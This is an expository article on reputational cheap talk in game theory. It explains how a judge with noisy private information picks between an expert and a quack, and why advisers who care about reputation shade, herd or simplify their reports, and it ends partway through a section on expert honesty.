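# Choosing Between Advisers of Unknown Reliability: Reputational Cheap Talk with an Informed Judge

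## The judge's problem and the rules of the game

Reputational cheap talk is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It deals with speakers who can say anything without penalty and want their listener to think them competent. In the version treated here, a judge hears two speakers, knows that one has the facts and the other is bluffing, and has to choose one. Each speaker wants her to choose him. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) worked out what all three should do when the judge also knows a little about the matter. The judge in their account may be a person deciding which media source to rely on, a firm hiring a consultant or an attorney, a commission appointing an official, or a voter.

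### Two witnesses and a juror

Suppose two witnesses to a road collision contradict each other in court. One says it happened at 5:10 p.m., the other at 6:40, and a juror knows that only one of them was there. She was not there herself, but she drives home on that road and remembers that a road crew had closed it by six. The later time cannot be right, so she believes the first witness. If the second witness had said 5:30 instead, both accounts would fit what she knows, and she would have to choose between them on some other basis.

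Philosophers have mostly worried about a juror who knows less than the informed judge. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses and has no independent knowledge of the crime. He traces the puzzle to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The puzzle also arises in law. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, an essay on expert witnesses, quotes Judge Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how a jury could judge between two statements based on experience foreign to its own.

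Goldman suggests looking for evidence beyond the disputed claims. He considers the arguments the rivals give, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records. The model of Hörner and Onuchic has none of these. The speakers make bare claims, nobody else testifies, and neither speaker has a track record. But the judge has a rough idea of her own about the truth, which Goldman assumes his novice lacks.

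### Cheap talk, beliefs and equilibrium

A message is cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to send and nobody can prove it. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a college degree because earning one takes effort, and more effort for some people than for others. The employer learns nothing from the sentence "I am a good employee," because every applicant will say it. The judge likewise learns nothing from "I am the expert," so the speakers can reveal something only by talking about the facts.

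The *state* is the fact the advisers talk about. The judge's *prior* is what she believes before she hears or observes anything, and her *posterior* is what she believes afterwards. She gets from one to the other with Bayes' rule, multiplying her prior odds on one hypothesis over its rival by how many times likelier the evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose exactly one of two witnesses was at the scene, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the one. The first witness then gives a detail that a person who was there would give three times as often as a person who was not. Her odds that he was there rise from even to three to one, so her posterior is 3/4.

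The weight the judge should give a detail depends on how bluffers talk, which in turn depends on what she finds convincing. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The kind used here is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which Wolitzky (2024) defines for one sender and one receiver in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. The definition carries over to two speakers. Every message a speaker sends must serve him at least as well as any other message would, given how the judge will react. The judge must act as well as she can given her beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule whenever she hears something that the speakers' plans allow for.

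Bayes' rule does not determine what the judge should believe after a message that no adviser is expected to send, because applying it would require dividing by zero. The theory therefore lets her believe what she likes. This freedom does little harm in cheap talk. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare describes the usual device, in which the listener treats an unexpected message as if it were one of the expected ones, so a speaker gains nothing by sending it. The device fails when messages take money or effort to send. For example, if an employer promised to treat applicants without a degree as if they had one, applicants would soon stop getting degrees.

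*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding model of cheap talk, has a single adviser who certainly knows the state but wants a different action from the listener. This conflict differs from the one between expert and quack. Crawford and Sobel proved that such an adviser reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in, and that he can reveal more when the two sides' preferences are closer. In the simplest case, which the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through, the state is a number between 0 and 1, the listener wants her action to equal it, and the adviser wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias. If he can say only "low" or "high", the dividing line falls at 1/2 minus twice the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the listener takes the action 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". An adviser who sees exactly 0.3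 finds the two equally good, because he wants 0.4, which is halfway between them. Once the bias reaches 1/4, no information gets through.

Nobody in the judge's problem has a bias of that sort. The speakers care about the state, and what anyone does about it, only to the extent that it affects whom the judge picks.

### The benchmark model

Hörner and Onuchic's main model is a simple game. The state is a number between -1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker, the *expert*, sees it exactly. The other, the *quack*, sees nothing. Both speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge considers each equally likely to be. The speakers simultaneously send messages, each a number between -1 and 1. The judge also has a *private signal*, which the speakers cannot see. It equals the state plus an error that is equally likely to take any value between -e and e. The number e, between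 0 and 1, is the *noise bound*, so a smaller e means a better-informed judge. After seeing both messages and her signal, she picks a speaker. She gets a payoff of 1 if he is the expert and 0 otherwise. The speaker she picks gets 1 and the other gets 0. Her *selection rule* specifies whom she picks for every combination of messages and signal.

With e = 0.3 and a signal of 0.4, for example, the judge knows that the state lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and she has no reason to favour any value in that range over another. A message is *consistent* with her signal if it could be true, so a message of 0.6 is consistent and one of -0.2 is not.

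Under these payoffs, the judge gets 1 exactly when the expert does, so they want the same outcome and the quack wants the opposite. In the standard one-speaker game, as Wolitzky's survey describes it, talk can reveal everything when the speaker and listener have identical interests but is worthless when their interests are directly opposed. Here the judge faces one speaker of each kind and does not know which is which. The shared interest does not by itself make the expert honest, because he wants the judge to pick him and will report the truth only if doing so gets him picked.

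Hörner and Onuchic give reasons for most of their assumptions, and some of the assumptions matter more than they seem to.

The judge knows that one speaker is an expert who has the answer and the other is a quack. This assumption is meant for expert debates, court testimony and media commentary in which only one participant has privileged information. If each speaker were independently informed or uninformed, the judge could assess each one separately, using the other's message as one more piece of private information. With exactly one expert, credibility is relative, so whatever counts for one speaker counts against the other. The assumption also excludes the common situation in which both advisers are guessing.

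The model assumes that the speakers know each other's roles, so only the judge is uncertain about them. Real rivals may well be unsure about each other, and without the next assumption, this one would make the judge's problem trivial.

The judge must pick one of the two speakers. If she could refuse, she could ask both whether they were the expert and pick nobody if both said yes. A quack would then gain nothing by lying, and Hörner and Onuchic note that the judge could identify the expert perfectly. They also rule out payments, which would allow schemes like that of King Solomon, who found a child's real mother by making the two claimants reveal how much they cared. A voter with two candidates on the ballot, or a patient who needs treatment this week, is in roughly the judge's position. Someone who can reject both advisers is better placed than the judge in the model.

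The state lies on an interval, so some values are more moderate than others, which would not be true on a circle or an endless line. A blind guess near the middle fits the judge's signal more often than one near the end. With e = 0.3, a quack who says 0 will be consistent 30% of the time, but a quack who says 1 only 15% of the time, because half of the signals that would fit a 1 can arise only from states near the edge, since no states lie beyond it. This difference tempts the quack to play safe, and the judge has to choose her selection rule with that in mind.

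Hörner and Onuchic assume that the judge's error is evenly spread, and they think of the judge's knowledge as a stock of elementary facts that can expose a false claim. Their example is a listener who knows that Roman numerals had no zero and so catches a self-styled historian of Rome who says otherwise. Failing such a test is conclusive, but passing it doesn't show how close the speaker came to failing. The road closure in the collision case works the same way. The assumption is somewhat unrealistic, as they admit, because it makes a claim at the very edge of what the judge thinks possible exactly as plausible as one in the centre. They later replace it with a bell-shaped error, and they also relax the assumptions that each adviser is equally likely to be the expert and that all states are equally likely.

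### A judge who knows nothing

Without the private signal, the judge can do no better than choose an adviser at random. This is because a quack who does not know the state can still sound like an expert, as long as he knows how often an expert would say each thing.

Suppose the expert always reports the truth. To someone who doesn't know the truth, his messages are then spread evenly between -1 and 1, and the quack can produce the same spread by drawing a number at random. Suppose the judge hears 0.62 from one speaker and -0.15 from the other. The expert and the quack were each equally likely to send either message, so Bayes' rule leaves her at even odds about which speaker is the expert.

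Honesty plays no special part in the argument. Let the expert follow any habit whatever, exaggerating, rounding, or speaking in code, and let each speaker, when he is the quack, draw his messages at random with the frequencies he would have shown as the expert. The pair of messages then has the same distribution whichever speaker is the expert. Now fix any selection rule, however clever, and call a the probability that it picks speaker 1 when the messages arise in this way. If speaker 1 is the quack, he wins with probability a. If speaker 2 is the quack, he wins with probability 1 - a. The two cases are equally likely, so on average the quack wins with probability

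½ · a + ½ · (1 - a) = ½.

Whatever rule the judge uses, the quack can get himself chosen at least half the time, so in equilibrium she picks the expert at most half the time. She can always reach one half by ignoring both speakers. Goldman cites the philosopher John Hardwig, who holds that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Under these rules, that is exactly true of a judge with no signal.

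The quack cannot copy the match between an expert's messages and the state. He can say 0.62 as often as an expert would, but he cannot arrange to say it when the state is 0.62. A judge with even a poor signal can sometimes notice the difference, and this is her only advantage over tossing a coin.

### Many equilibria

The judge's own signal does not guarantee that she can identify the expert. Like every cheap-talk game, this one has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages convey no information. Both speakers, including the expert, name a number at random, and the judge tosses a coin, so she picks the expert half the time. The expert has no reason to speak more carefully because the judge ignores both messages, and the judge has no reason to listen because neither message depends on the state. However accurate her signal about the state is, it cannot help her tell the speakers apart.

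Hörner and Onuchic mention another equilibrium in which the reports convey some information. The expert reports only the sign of the state, plus or minus. The quack picks a sign at random. If the two signs differ, the judge picks the speaker whose sign matches that of her signal. If they agree, she tosses a coin.

Nobody gains by departing from this. The quack faces a symmetric problem, so plus and minus serve him equally well. The expert's hardest case is a state close to zero, where the judge's signal may easily mislead her. With e = 0.3 and a state of 0.05, the judge's signal is positive with probability 0.35/0.6, or about 58%. Against a quack who is equally likely to say plus or minus, the expert therefore wins about 54% of the time by truthfully saying plus and about 46% by saying minus. This advantage is small, but it grows as the state moves away from zero. If the judge hears one plus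 and one minus and her signal is 0.1, the state lies between -0.2 and 0.4. Two thirds of that range is positive, so she is right to pick the speaker who said plus, who is the expert with probability 2/3.

How often does she succeed overall? Half the time the quack happens to name the same sign as the expert, and her coin is right with probability 1/2. The other half of the time she relies on her signal, which misleads her only if its sign differs from that of the state. For that to be possible the state must lie within e of zero, which happens with probability e. Within that band the chance of a wrong sign falls steadily from 1/2 at zero to nothing at the edge, so it averages 1/4. The signal therefore has the wrong sign with probability e/4, and the judge finds the expert with probability

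½ · ½ + ½ · (1 - e/4) = 3/4 - e/8.

At e = 0.3 this comes to 0.7125. It rises towards 0.75 as the noise bound shrinks towards zero and falls towards 0.625 as it grows towards 1. Even a judge whose signal is almost perfect misses the expert about a quarter of the time, because a quack choosing between two words picks the right one half the time, and she then has no way to tell the speakers apart. The two-word limit causes more of her errors than the noise in her own information does. At e = 0.3, matching signs account for 25 percentage points of error and misleading signals for less than 4.

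The same rules allow equilibria with success rates of 50% and 71%, so the theory needs some way of choosing between them. Hörner and Onuchic choose the equilibrium that gives the judge the highest chance of finding the expert. As Wolitzky notes, Sobel and Crawford similarly argued informally for the most informative equilibrium in their own game, and later theorists found some formal support for it. The choice is reasonable for studying how much a judge could hope to learn, but weaker as a forecast. Nothing in the rules moves the three players out of babbling once they all expect it, because the expert has no reason to send informative messages to a judge who ignores them.

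In the equilibrium they choose, the *honest equilibrium*, the expert reports the exact state. The quack draws a number at random from the whole scale, so his messages have the same distribution as the expert's. If only one message is consistent with the judge's signal, she picks the speaker who sent it. If both are, she faces a *tie*, because she thinks each speaker equally likely to be the expert, and she leans towards the more extreme claim. This doesn't lower her chance of being right, and it removes the quack's reason to keep to the middle, where a guess is more often consistent.

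## Why advisers paid in reputation shade the truth

Most of the older theory concerns a single adviser. For example, an analyst tells an investor whether a company will do well, and the investor judges the analyst's ability after seeing how the company does. The analyst has no stake in the company and only wants to look competent. These incentives usually do not keep him honest, even though passing on what he knows seems the surest way to look well informed.

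Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, gave the model its general form. An adviser receives a private signal about the state and sends a message. His *ability* is the accuracy of that signal, and in the basic version nobody knows it, including him. An evaluator later sees the true state and uses it and the message to update her belief about his ability by Bayes' rule. That belief is his *reputation*, and his payoff rises with it. This is a *belief-based reward* because it depends on what she thinks of him and doesn't require her to choose anything. In Hörner and Onuchic's game, by contrast, the judge has to pick someone after seeing only a noisy signal of the state.

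The usual defence of belief-based rewards is that reputation represents future income, because clients pay more for advisers they think able. In *Learning from Experts*, a survey of the field, Valsecchi (2018) accepts this connection but calls reputation only a proxy for the role of advice in actual decisions.

The evaluator needs some way to check what advisers tell her. In *Supplementary Material on Reputational Cheap Talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) studied a version of the model in which she never observes the state, and found that advisers conveyed no information unless the prior was exactly balanced. If one message led to a better reputation than another, every adviser would send it.

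### Honesty with two signals

Suppose the state is either high or low, and an adviser receives a high or low signal about it. An adviser of ability t gets the correct signal with probability (1 + t)/2, so the signal is random at ability 0 and always correct at ability 1. Let half of all advisers have ability 0.8 and the other half 0.4. The good advisers then get the correct signal 90% of the time and the weak ones 70%. Expected ability is 0.6, so an adviser who does not know which kind he is believes his signal is correct with probability 0.8.

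If the evaluator expects honest reports, a correct report raises her belief that the adviser is good from 1/2 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 9/16, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1/4. The adviser therefore wants to be right, so he names the state he thinks is more likely, which is the one his signal points to when the prior is even.

Now suppose everyone thinks the high state is 90% likely, and the adviser's signal is low. The prior odds are nine to one for high and the signal favors low by four to one, which leaves odds of nine to four for high, or about 69%. He says "high" because that gives him an expected reputation of 0.47, compared with 0.35 if he says "low".

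A contrary signal can outweigh the prior only if the prior odds are no longer than (1 + t) to (1 - t), where t now stands for expected ability. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium only when the prior probability of the high state lies between

(1 - t)/2 and (1 + t)/2.

At t = 0.6 the range runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Outside it, an adviser whose signal agrees with the prior would still report it truthfully, but one with a contrary signal would send the same message. The evaluator knows this and learns nothing from the message, so lying doesn't improve the adviser's reputation, which stays at 1/2.

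When an adviser shades the truth, his client loses information she needs. If the high state has a prior probability of 90%, an adviser who sees a low signal lowers his estimate to 69%, and one who sees a high signal raises it to 97%. An investor who should go ahead only if the chance is above 80% needs to know which signal her adviser saw, but he tells her the same thing either way.

Inside the range, honesty is possible but not assured, because babbling is also an equilibrium. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a third equilibrium in which advisers sometimes lie. In that third equilibrium, at a prior of 0.7 and expected ability of 0.6, an adviser with a high signal always reports it, while one with a low signal reports it 80% of the time.

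The range is wider for advisers with better reputations. It runs from 0.4 to 0.6 when expected ability is 0.2, and from 0.05 to 0.95 when it is 0.9. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a later analysis that uses stock analysts as its test case, similarly predicts that people with strong reputations are less likely to follow others, because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome harms them less.

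### Copying whoever spoke first

This line of work began with *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which builds on an idea of the economist Bengt Holmström. In its model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers receive an informative signal and dumb ones receive noise, but neither manager knows which type he is. The labour market sees both decisions and how the investment turned out. The second manager may ignore his own information and copy the first, behaviour known as *reputational herding*.

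Their explanation depended on smart managers' signals being linked. As Moreno de Barreda puts it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011), smart agents see "a piece of the same truth" while dumb ones see unrelated noise. Two smart managers therefore tend to agree, and a manager who contradicts his predecessor raises the suspicion that one of them is dumb. If both invest and lose money, they share the blame, because the market can put the loss down to bad luck that would have fooled any smart manager.

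Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not require this correlation, contrary to what Scharfstein and Stein believed. The two-signal example shows why. If the prior is even, expected ability is 0.6 and the signals are independent, a first manager who honestly reports a high signal moves everyone's belief to 80%, exactly the edge of the honest range. A second manager with a low signal is then back at even odds and does not care which way he reports. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed an initial prior that put the second manager at this point of indifference, so a little correlation was enough to make him copy. But if the prior starts at 55%, the first manager's report moves belief to 83%, which is outside the honest range, and the second manager copies without any correlation. Whatever the initial prior, in a long enough line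 of such managers someone starts copying, and everyone after him does the same.

People who invest their own money also copy each other once the visible evidence outweighs any one person's private information. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that with independent two-valued signals, this copying works the same way as it does among managers concerned with reputation, but the consequences can differ. In the example that starts at 55%, a high signal followed by a low one leaves the true probability at 55%. If the investment makes sense only above 60%, an owner who saw both signals would decline it, while the second manager would invest because he is concerned about his reputation.

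### Small lies and the pull of the expected

Advisers can remain honest in the two-signal case partly because the only available lie is a big one. An adviser who saw "low" can only say "low" or "high", and over a fair range of priors, reporting the opposite signal is too large a distortion to be worthwhile. Most real information comes in degrees, which makes smaller distortions possible. For example, a forecaster who privately expects growth of 6% can say 5.8%.

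For honesty to be an equilibrium with such signals, the adviser must have nothing to gain from shading his report slightly in either direction, whatever signal he gets. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved in *Reputational cheap talk* that honest reporting over any interval of signals is impossible for an open and dense set of priors and payoff functions, which means for nearly all of them. As long as report and state together reveal something about ability, different reports lead to different reputations, and the small gains and losses from shading cancel exactly only by coincidence. If they do cancel, a slight change in the prior, or in how much the adviser values each level of reputation, is enough to stop them from cancelling.

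Advisers paid in reputation do report truthfully in some settings, two of which resemble the judge's problem. In one, the state can take any value in a continuous range, and the adviser's signal is either exactly right or pure noise, but he cannot tell which. Only the number he saw has any chance of being exactly right, so he reports it. In the other, the state is a point on a circle and all points are equally likely beforehand, so there is no more expected answer towards which he could shade his report.

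In both of the main examples Ottaviani and Sørensen work through, the adviser shades his report towards whatever the prior favours, if it favours anything. In one example, his signal equals the state plus symmetric noise, abler advisers have less noise, and the prior has a single peak in the middle. Suppose everyone expects growth of about 2%, the forecaster's signal says 6%, and the signal is as precise as the prior. His own best guess is then 4%. An evaluator who takes him at his word will judge him by the distance between the signal he reports and the growth that occurs, so if the uncertainty is bell-shaped, he does best to claim that his signal was 4%. A claim of 6% would probably miss by more and look like the product of a noisy signal.

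A rational evaluator allows for this. If forecasters always halve the distance from 2%, she will read a reported 4% as a signal of 6%. But then a forecaster with a signal of 6% will report 3%, so that she reads it as 4%. No rule that reveals his exact signal is stable, because however she interprets his reports, he wants her to infer a signal slightly closer to the prior average than his own. Vaguer reports can be stable. In the bell-shaped case, there is always an equilibrium in which the forecaster says only whether his signal was above or below the prior average. This doesn't mislead the evaluator, because she knows how imprecise his report is, but she learns less than he knows.

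Oddly, the adviser does not profit from shading the truth. Bayesian beliefs about him will, on average, equal what they were at the start, so if his payoff is proportional to his reputation, he expects the same payoff from honesty, vagueness and babbling. Shading the truth leaves clients with less information about the state and future employers with less information about him.

### Direction without strength

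How vague does the language have to be? Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, answered this for a particular kind of signal. The state x and the signal s both lie between -1 and 1, ability t lies between 0 and 1, and the probability density of the signal is

(1 + s·t·x)/2.

The sign of the signal s gives the direction of the evidence, and its size gives the strength. A signal of 0 gives no information about the state. The more able the adviser, the more closely the signal is related to the state.

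The 2004 supplement explains why the adviser plays down strong evidence here. If the evaluator believes every report, an honest adviser expects to keep his present reputation on average, whatever his signal. Suppose his signal is 0.8 and he reports 0.5. That report helps his reputation more the higher the state turns out to be. An adviser whose signal really is 0.5 expects no change in reputation from reporting it. An adviser with a signal of 0.8 is more confident that the state is high, so he expects to gain from the same report. By similar reasoning, claiming more than 0.8 makes him worse off, and so does claiming zero or less. His best report is therefore between zero, which means no news, and his true signal of 0.8.

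Advisers use at most two messages in equilibrium, roughly "up" and "down". The proof is short when the prior average of the state is zero. We can label each message by m, the average signal of the advisers who send it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an adviser with signal s gets a payoff of (m - s)·k(m) from message m, where k falls as m rises and equals zero at m = 0. For any two messages used in equilibrium, some adviser with a signal a between their averages must be indifferent between them. Since m - a is negative for the lower message and positive for the higher one, the two payoffs can be equal only if k has opposite signs at the two messages. The lower message must therefore be below zero and the higher one above it. A third message would have to be at zero or on the same side of zero as another message, and neither is possible.

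Often an adviser cannot credibly send even two different messages. If signals are graded, the state is either -1 or 1, and expected ability is 1/2, he can convey something only when the prior probability of the high state is between about 49.3% and 50.7%. With the two-valued signal, the same expected ability gave a range from 25% to 75%. The range is narrower partly because many graded signals are weak, but most advisers with something to say cannot convey it when the prior is only slightly away from 50%. If a first adviser speaks at even odds and says "up", belief rises to 62.5%, and the next adviser of the same expected ability already has no credibility. Outside the range from one third to two thirds, no adviser is credible, whatever his reputation.

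An adviser with a better reputation can give less useful advice. At a prior of 50.5%, Ottaviani and Sørensen compare an adviser of expected ability 0.50 with one of 0.49. In the equilibrium they select, hearing "up" from the weaker adviser raises belief to 67.07%, compared with 67.06% from the stronger one. A client whose decision depends on whether belief passes a threshold between those figures should consult the weaker adviser. Even this small difference rules out a general theorem that better advisers give more useful advice.

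The limit of two messages depends on the exact form of the signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen found an equilibrium with three messages after changing the noise so that uninformed advisers receive extreme signals more often. This makes extreme reports look worse and leaves room for a message in the middle. The limit depends less on the adviser's motive. If he also cares how well the client's decision turns out, he is still tempted to shade the truth, because a very small lie does almost no harm to the decision. As long as he cares enough about his reputation, he still sends at most two messages, or three when the prior average is exactly zero.

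### Leaving out the conditions

Advisers can also be vague about when their advice applies. A doctor may say "have the treatment" or "have the treatment if your blood pressure stays below a certain level". Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, examined why an adviser who knows of such a condition might leave it out.

In Davies's model, an action is equally likely to be good or bad. The adviser can recommend it outright or subject to a condition. If he is competent, the condition predicts whether the action is good; if he is not, it is worthless. He does not know whether he is competent. The client can check that a stated condition would be a sensible predictor, but she does not know what conditions he might have mentioned, so she cannot fault him for leaving one out. Outright advice is right half the time whether or not he is competent, so she learns nothing about his competence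 from the result. Conditional advice is right more often on average, but she can learn something about his competence from whether it succeeds.

In one of Davies's cases, a quarter of advisers are competent, and a competent adviser's condition leads to the right choice 90% of the time. Conditional advice is right 60% of the time overall. Success raises the client's belief in the adviser's competence from 25% to 37.5%, and failure lowers it to about 6%. His average reputation is unchanged, so if his payoff is proportional to reputation, he gives the condition and benefits from being right more often. He holds it back only if he loses more from a fall in reputation than he gains from a rise. Davies gives him one unit for a correct decision plus a wage multiplied by the square root of his reputation, and he leaves out the condition once the wage exceeds about 3.07 units.

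A threat of dismissal makes the adviser much more cautious. Suppose he keeps his wage only if the client's belief in him ends no lower than it started. Outright advice keeps the wage safe, while conditional advice puts it at risk 40% of the time, so he now gives the condition only if the wage is at most a quarter of a unit. Davies notes that the client could get the fuller advice by promising to keep him whatever happens, or by making clear that she will not hire him again, because either would leave him with no reputation at stake.

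Davies's adviser is cautious in this way only if he dislikes the risk. The adviser in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models shades the truth even when he is indifferent to risk, because he is trying to match a state he can partly predict.

### Advisers who know their own ability

So far we have assumed that the adviser knows no more about his talent than the evaluator does. An adviser with some experience probably does know more, and this gives him a reason to go against the prior.

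Suppose the advisers of ability 0.8 and 0.4 from the earlier example each know their own ability, and the prior for the high state is 85%. When neither knew his ability, their reports conveyed no information at this prior. Now a good adviser who sees a low signal believes it, because his signal is reliable enough to outweigh the prior. A weak adviser who sees the same signal still thinks the high state is about 71% likely. If each named the state he thought likelier, only good advisers would ever say "low". Saying "low" would then prove that an adviser was good, whatever the state turned out to be, so every weak adviser would start saying it too.

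In equilibrium, the good adviser reports his signal. The weak adviser with a low signal says "low" about two thirds of the time, even though he thinks it is probably wrong, and "high" the rest of the time. Contradicting the prior is less risky for a good adviser, so it earns some credit, but not enough to make every weak adviser do it. Economists call the weak adviser's willingness to contradict the prior *anti-herding*. The client benefits somewhat, because some information now gets through at a prior where none did before. In the version with graded signals, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that an informative equilibrium exists for any prior when advisers know their ability, because the most able are always confident enough to contradict it.

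Such an adviser may exaggerate his evidence or play it down, depending on what the evaluator thinks he is reporting. If she expects his raw signal, he still shades it towards the prior in the main examples, though a more able adviser may shade it less. If she expects his overall conclusion, he exaggerates, because able people have better evidence and so reach conclusions further from the prior, and he wants to look able.

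Most people know their own ability only partly. In a 2000 comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate how much self-knowledge it takes to stop a second adviser from copying the first. Suppose half of advisers are smart, and each gets a private hint about whether he is smart. If smart advisers all see the same signal, the second adviser copies unless a favourable hint makes him more than 2/3 likely to be smart. If their signals are independent and correct 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 60%. Between these two thresholds, herding requires Scharfstein and Stein's blame-sharing. Above both, some advisers with unfavourable hints contradict their predecessor when they would do better to agree.

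Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, found both distortions in a single career. In their model, a manager knows his own ability and adjusts an investment each year as new information arrives. An able manager's early information is precise, so he should respond to it strongly, and every new manager therefore overreacts to look able. Later the incentive reverses, because a large change would suggest that his earlier decisions rested on poor information. He then sticks to those decisions and responds too little to what he learns. The manager makes the investment himself, and observers judge him by his actions without learning the true state.

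In Levy (2004), too, decision makers who know their ability go against the prior too readily in order to show it. Valsecchi describes a model by Li in which an adviser reports twice before the state becomes known, and changing his report can be a sign of ability. This can happen if an able adviser's information improves faster between the two reports than a weak one's, because repeating the first report may then suggest that he has learned little.

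### When a rival matters

Ottaviani and Sørensen proved in *Reputational cheap talk* that, under certain conditions, two advisers who compete for the same reputation each behave as they would alone. The advisers' abilities must be independent of each other and of the state, and their signals must be independent given the state and their abilities. Each adviser's payoff may depend on everyone's ability, but he must value it as an expected utility, which is the average of his payoffs for each possible combination of abilities, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each combination is.

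Suppose an adviser earns a larger bonus the more likely it seems that he is good and his rival is not. His message affects the evaluator's opinion of him but not of his rival, because the advisers' signals are independent. He also cannot predict whether the rival's reputation will rise or fall, since on average it stays the same. If the rival has an even chance of being good, the adviser's expected bonus is half his own reputation. The message that maximizes his reputation therefore also maximizes his bonus, so he sends the same message, shaded in the same way, as he would with no rival.

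When the signals of good advisers are correlated, an adviser's message does affect the rival's standing, and the result no longer holds. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, studied a second expert who is worth most to the market if he is the only smart one. Agreeing with the first expert makes it seem more likely that both are smart, which helps his reputation but makes his talent seem less scarce. If being the only smart expert is valuable enough, he contradicts the first. So a rival can lead an adviser to disagree as well as to agree, depending on how the market values a talent that others share.

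Ottaviani and Sørensen note that their theorem does not cover the case where the adviser with the highest expected ability takes the whole reward. Averaging over the possible abilities is not enough in that case, because a small lead in reputation earns the same reward as a large one. Forecasting contests have similar prizes, and so does the judge's problem. In Hörner and Onuchic's game, the abilities are also not independent, because exactly one of the two speakers is the expert.

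## Why better-informed speakers stay honest, and why debate rules add nothing

In the main model, an expert who knows everything faces a quack who knows nothing, and honesty is the expert's best plan. Real advisers seldom differ this much, because specialists can be wrong and their less qualified rivals usually know something. In the January draft of their paper, Hörner and Onuchic only conjectured that the better-informed speaker would stay honest when both have partial information. The November revision proves this for a large class of cases. It also proves that the judge gains nothing by changing the rules of the debate or by announcing in advance how she will choose.

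### The truth-telling game

Suppose the expert must report what he knows, so that only the judge and the quack have decisions to make. The judge has to pick one of the two speakers, so she is right exactly when the quack loses. This makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hörner and Onuchic call it the *truth-telling game*.

A *saddle point* of such a game is a pair of plans with two guarantees. The quack's plan gets him picked with probability at least v, whatever selection rule the judge uses. The judge's rule keeps that probability to at most v, whatever the quack says. Neither can do better by changing plans, and v is called the *value* of the game. A game cannot have two values. If one saddle point guaranteed the quack 0.2 and another held him to 0.1, then playing the quack's plan from the first against the judge's rule from the second would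 get him picked with probability at least 0.2 and at most 0.1, which is impossible.

A judge with no private signal can do no better than toss a coin, so v is 1/2. In the main model, where her signal has noise bound e, a quack who spreads his messages evenly over the scale is consistent with probability e - e²/3. When he is, she picks him half the time on average, so

v = e/2 - e²/6.

At e = 0.2 she therefore picks the quack 9.3% of the time and the expert 90.7% of the time.

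In the full game the expert is free to lie, so a saddle point is an equilibrium for all three players only if he would choose to tell the truth.

### Partial knowledge on both sides

In Theorem 2 of the November revision, the expert has a noisy signal of the state and the quack has a *garbled* copy of it, meaning the expert's signal with more noise added. For example, the quack might have read a careless summary of a study that the expert has read in full. He knows something, but nothing that would improve on what the expert knows. A quack with no information is the extreme case, in which the added noise drowns out the signal completely. By the theorem, the truth-telling game with these signals has a saddle point, and at every saddle point the expert does best to report his signal truthfully, except perhaps after signals that have probability zero. This also holds when the judge thinks one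 speaker is more likely to be the expert, but it requires a technical condition, roughly that the quack's beliefs about the expert's signal change smoothly with his own signal.

A two-valued example shows how this works. The state is high or low with equal probability, and the expert's signal is right 90% of the time. The quack's copy matches the expert's signal 70% of the time. The judge's own signal is right 80% of the time, so it matches the expert's signal with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. In equilibrium both speakers report what they saw. If they agree, the judge tosses a coin, and if they disagree, she picks the one whose report matches her signal. She finds the expert with probability

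0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.572.

Against a quack who knew nothing and guessed, the judge would succeed 62% of the time. A quack with some knowledge lowers her success rate because he agrees with the expert more often, and when they agree she can only flip a coin.

The expert's own errors do less harm. The judge is trying to identify the expert, not the state, so his signal plays the role of the state, and her signal predicts it less accurately than it predicts the state itself. If the judge were never wrong, the expert's signal would match his 80% of the time instead of 74%, and her success rate would rise only from 57.2% to 59%.

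The usual theorems for proving that a saddle point exists do not apply here, because the speakers can send any of infinitely many messages and the judge's rule may jump abruptly from one speaker to the other. In the January draft, Hörner and Onuchic instead constructed selection rules explicitly for the main model, and for bell-shaped noise they had to assume that an equilibrium of the truth-telling game existed. In November they limited how heavily the quack could concentrate his messages, used a standard minimax theorem to find a saddle point for each limit, and then relaxed the limit step by step.

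The value also has a lower bound. Two of the expert's possible signals, drawn at random, overlap to the extent that the judge's own signal could fail to distinguish them. A quack can secure half the average overlap by ignoring his information and making each report as often as the expert does. In the main model, where the quack has no information and both the states and the noise are evenly spread, the average overlap is e - e²/3. The value is exactly half of that, so the quack can do no better than copy the expert's frequencies.

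### Why the expert gains nothing by lying

Suppose speaker 1 is the expert, his signal is 0.5, and he considers saying 0.6. For some combinations of what the other speaker says and what the judge has observed, he would win by lying but lose by telling the truth. For others, the reverse is true. He should lie only if the first kind of case outweighs the second.

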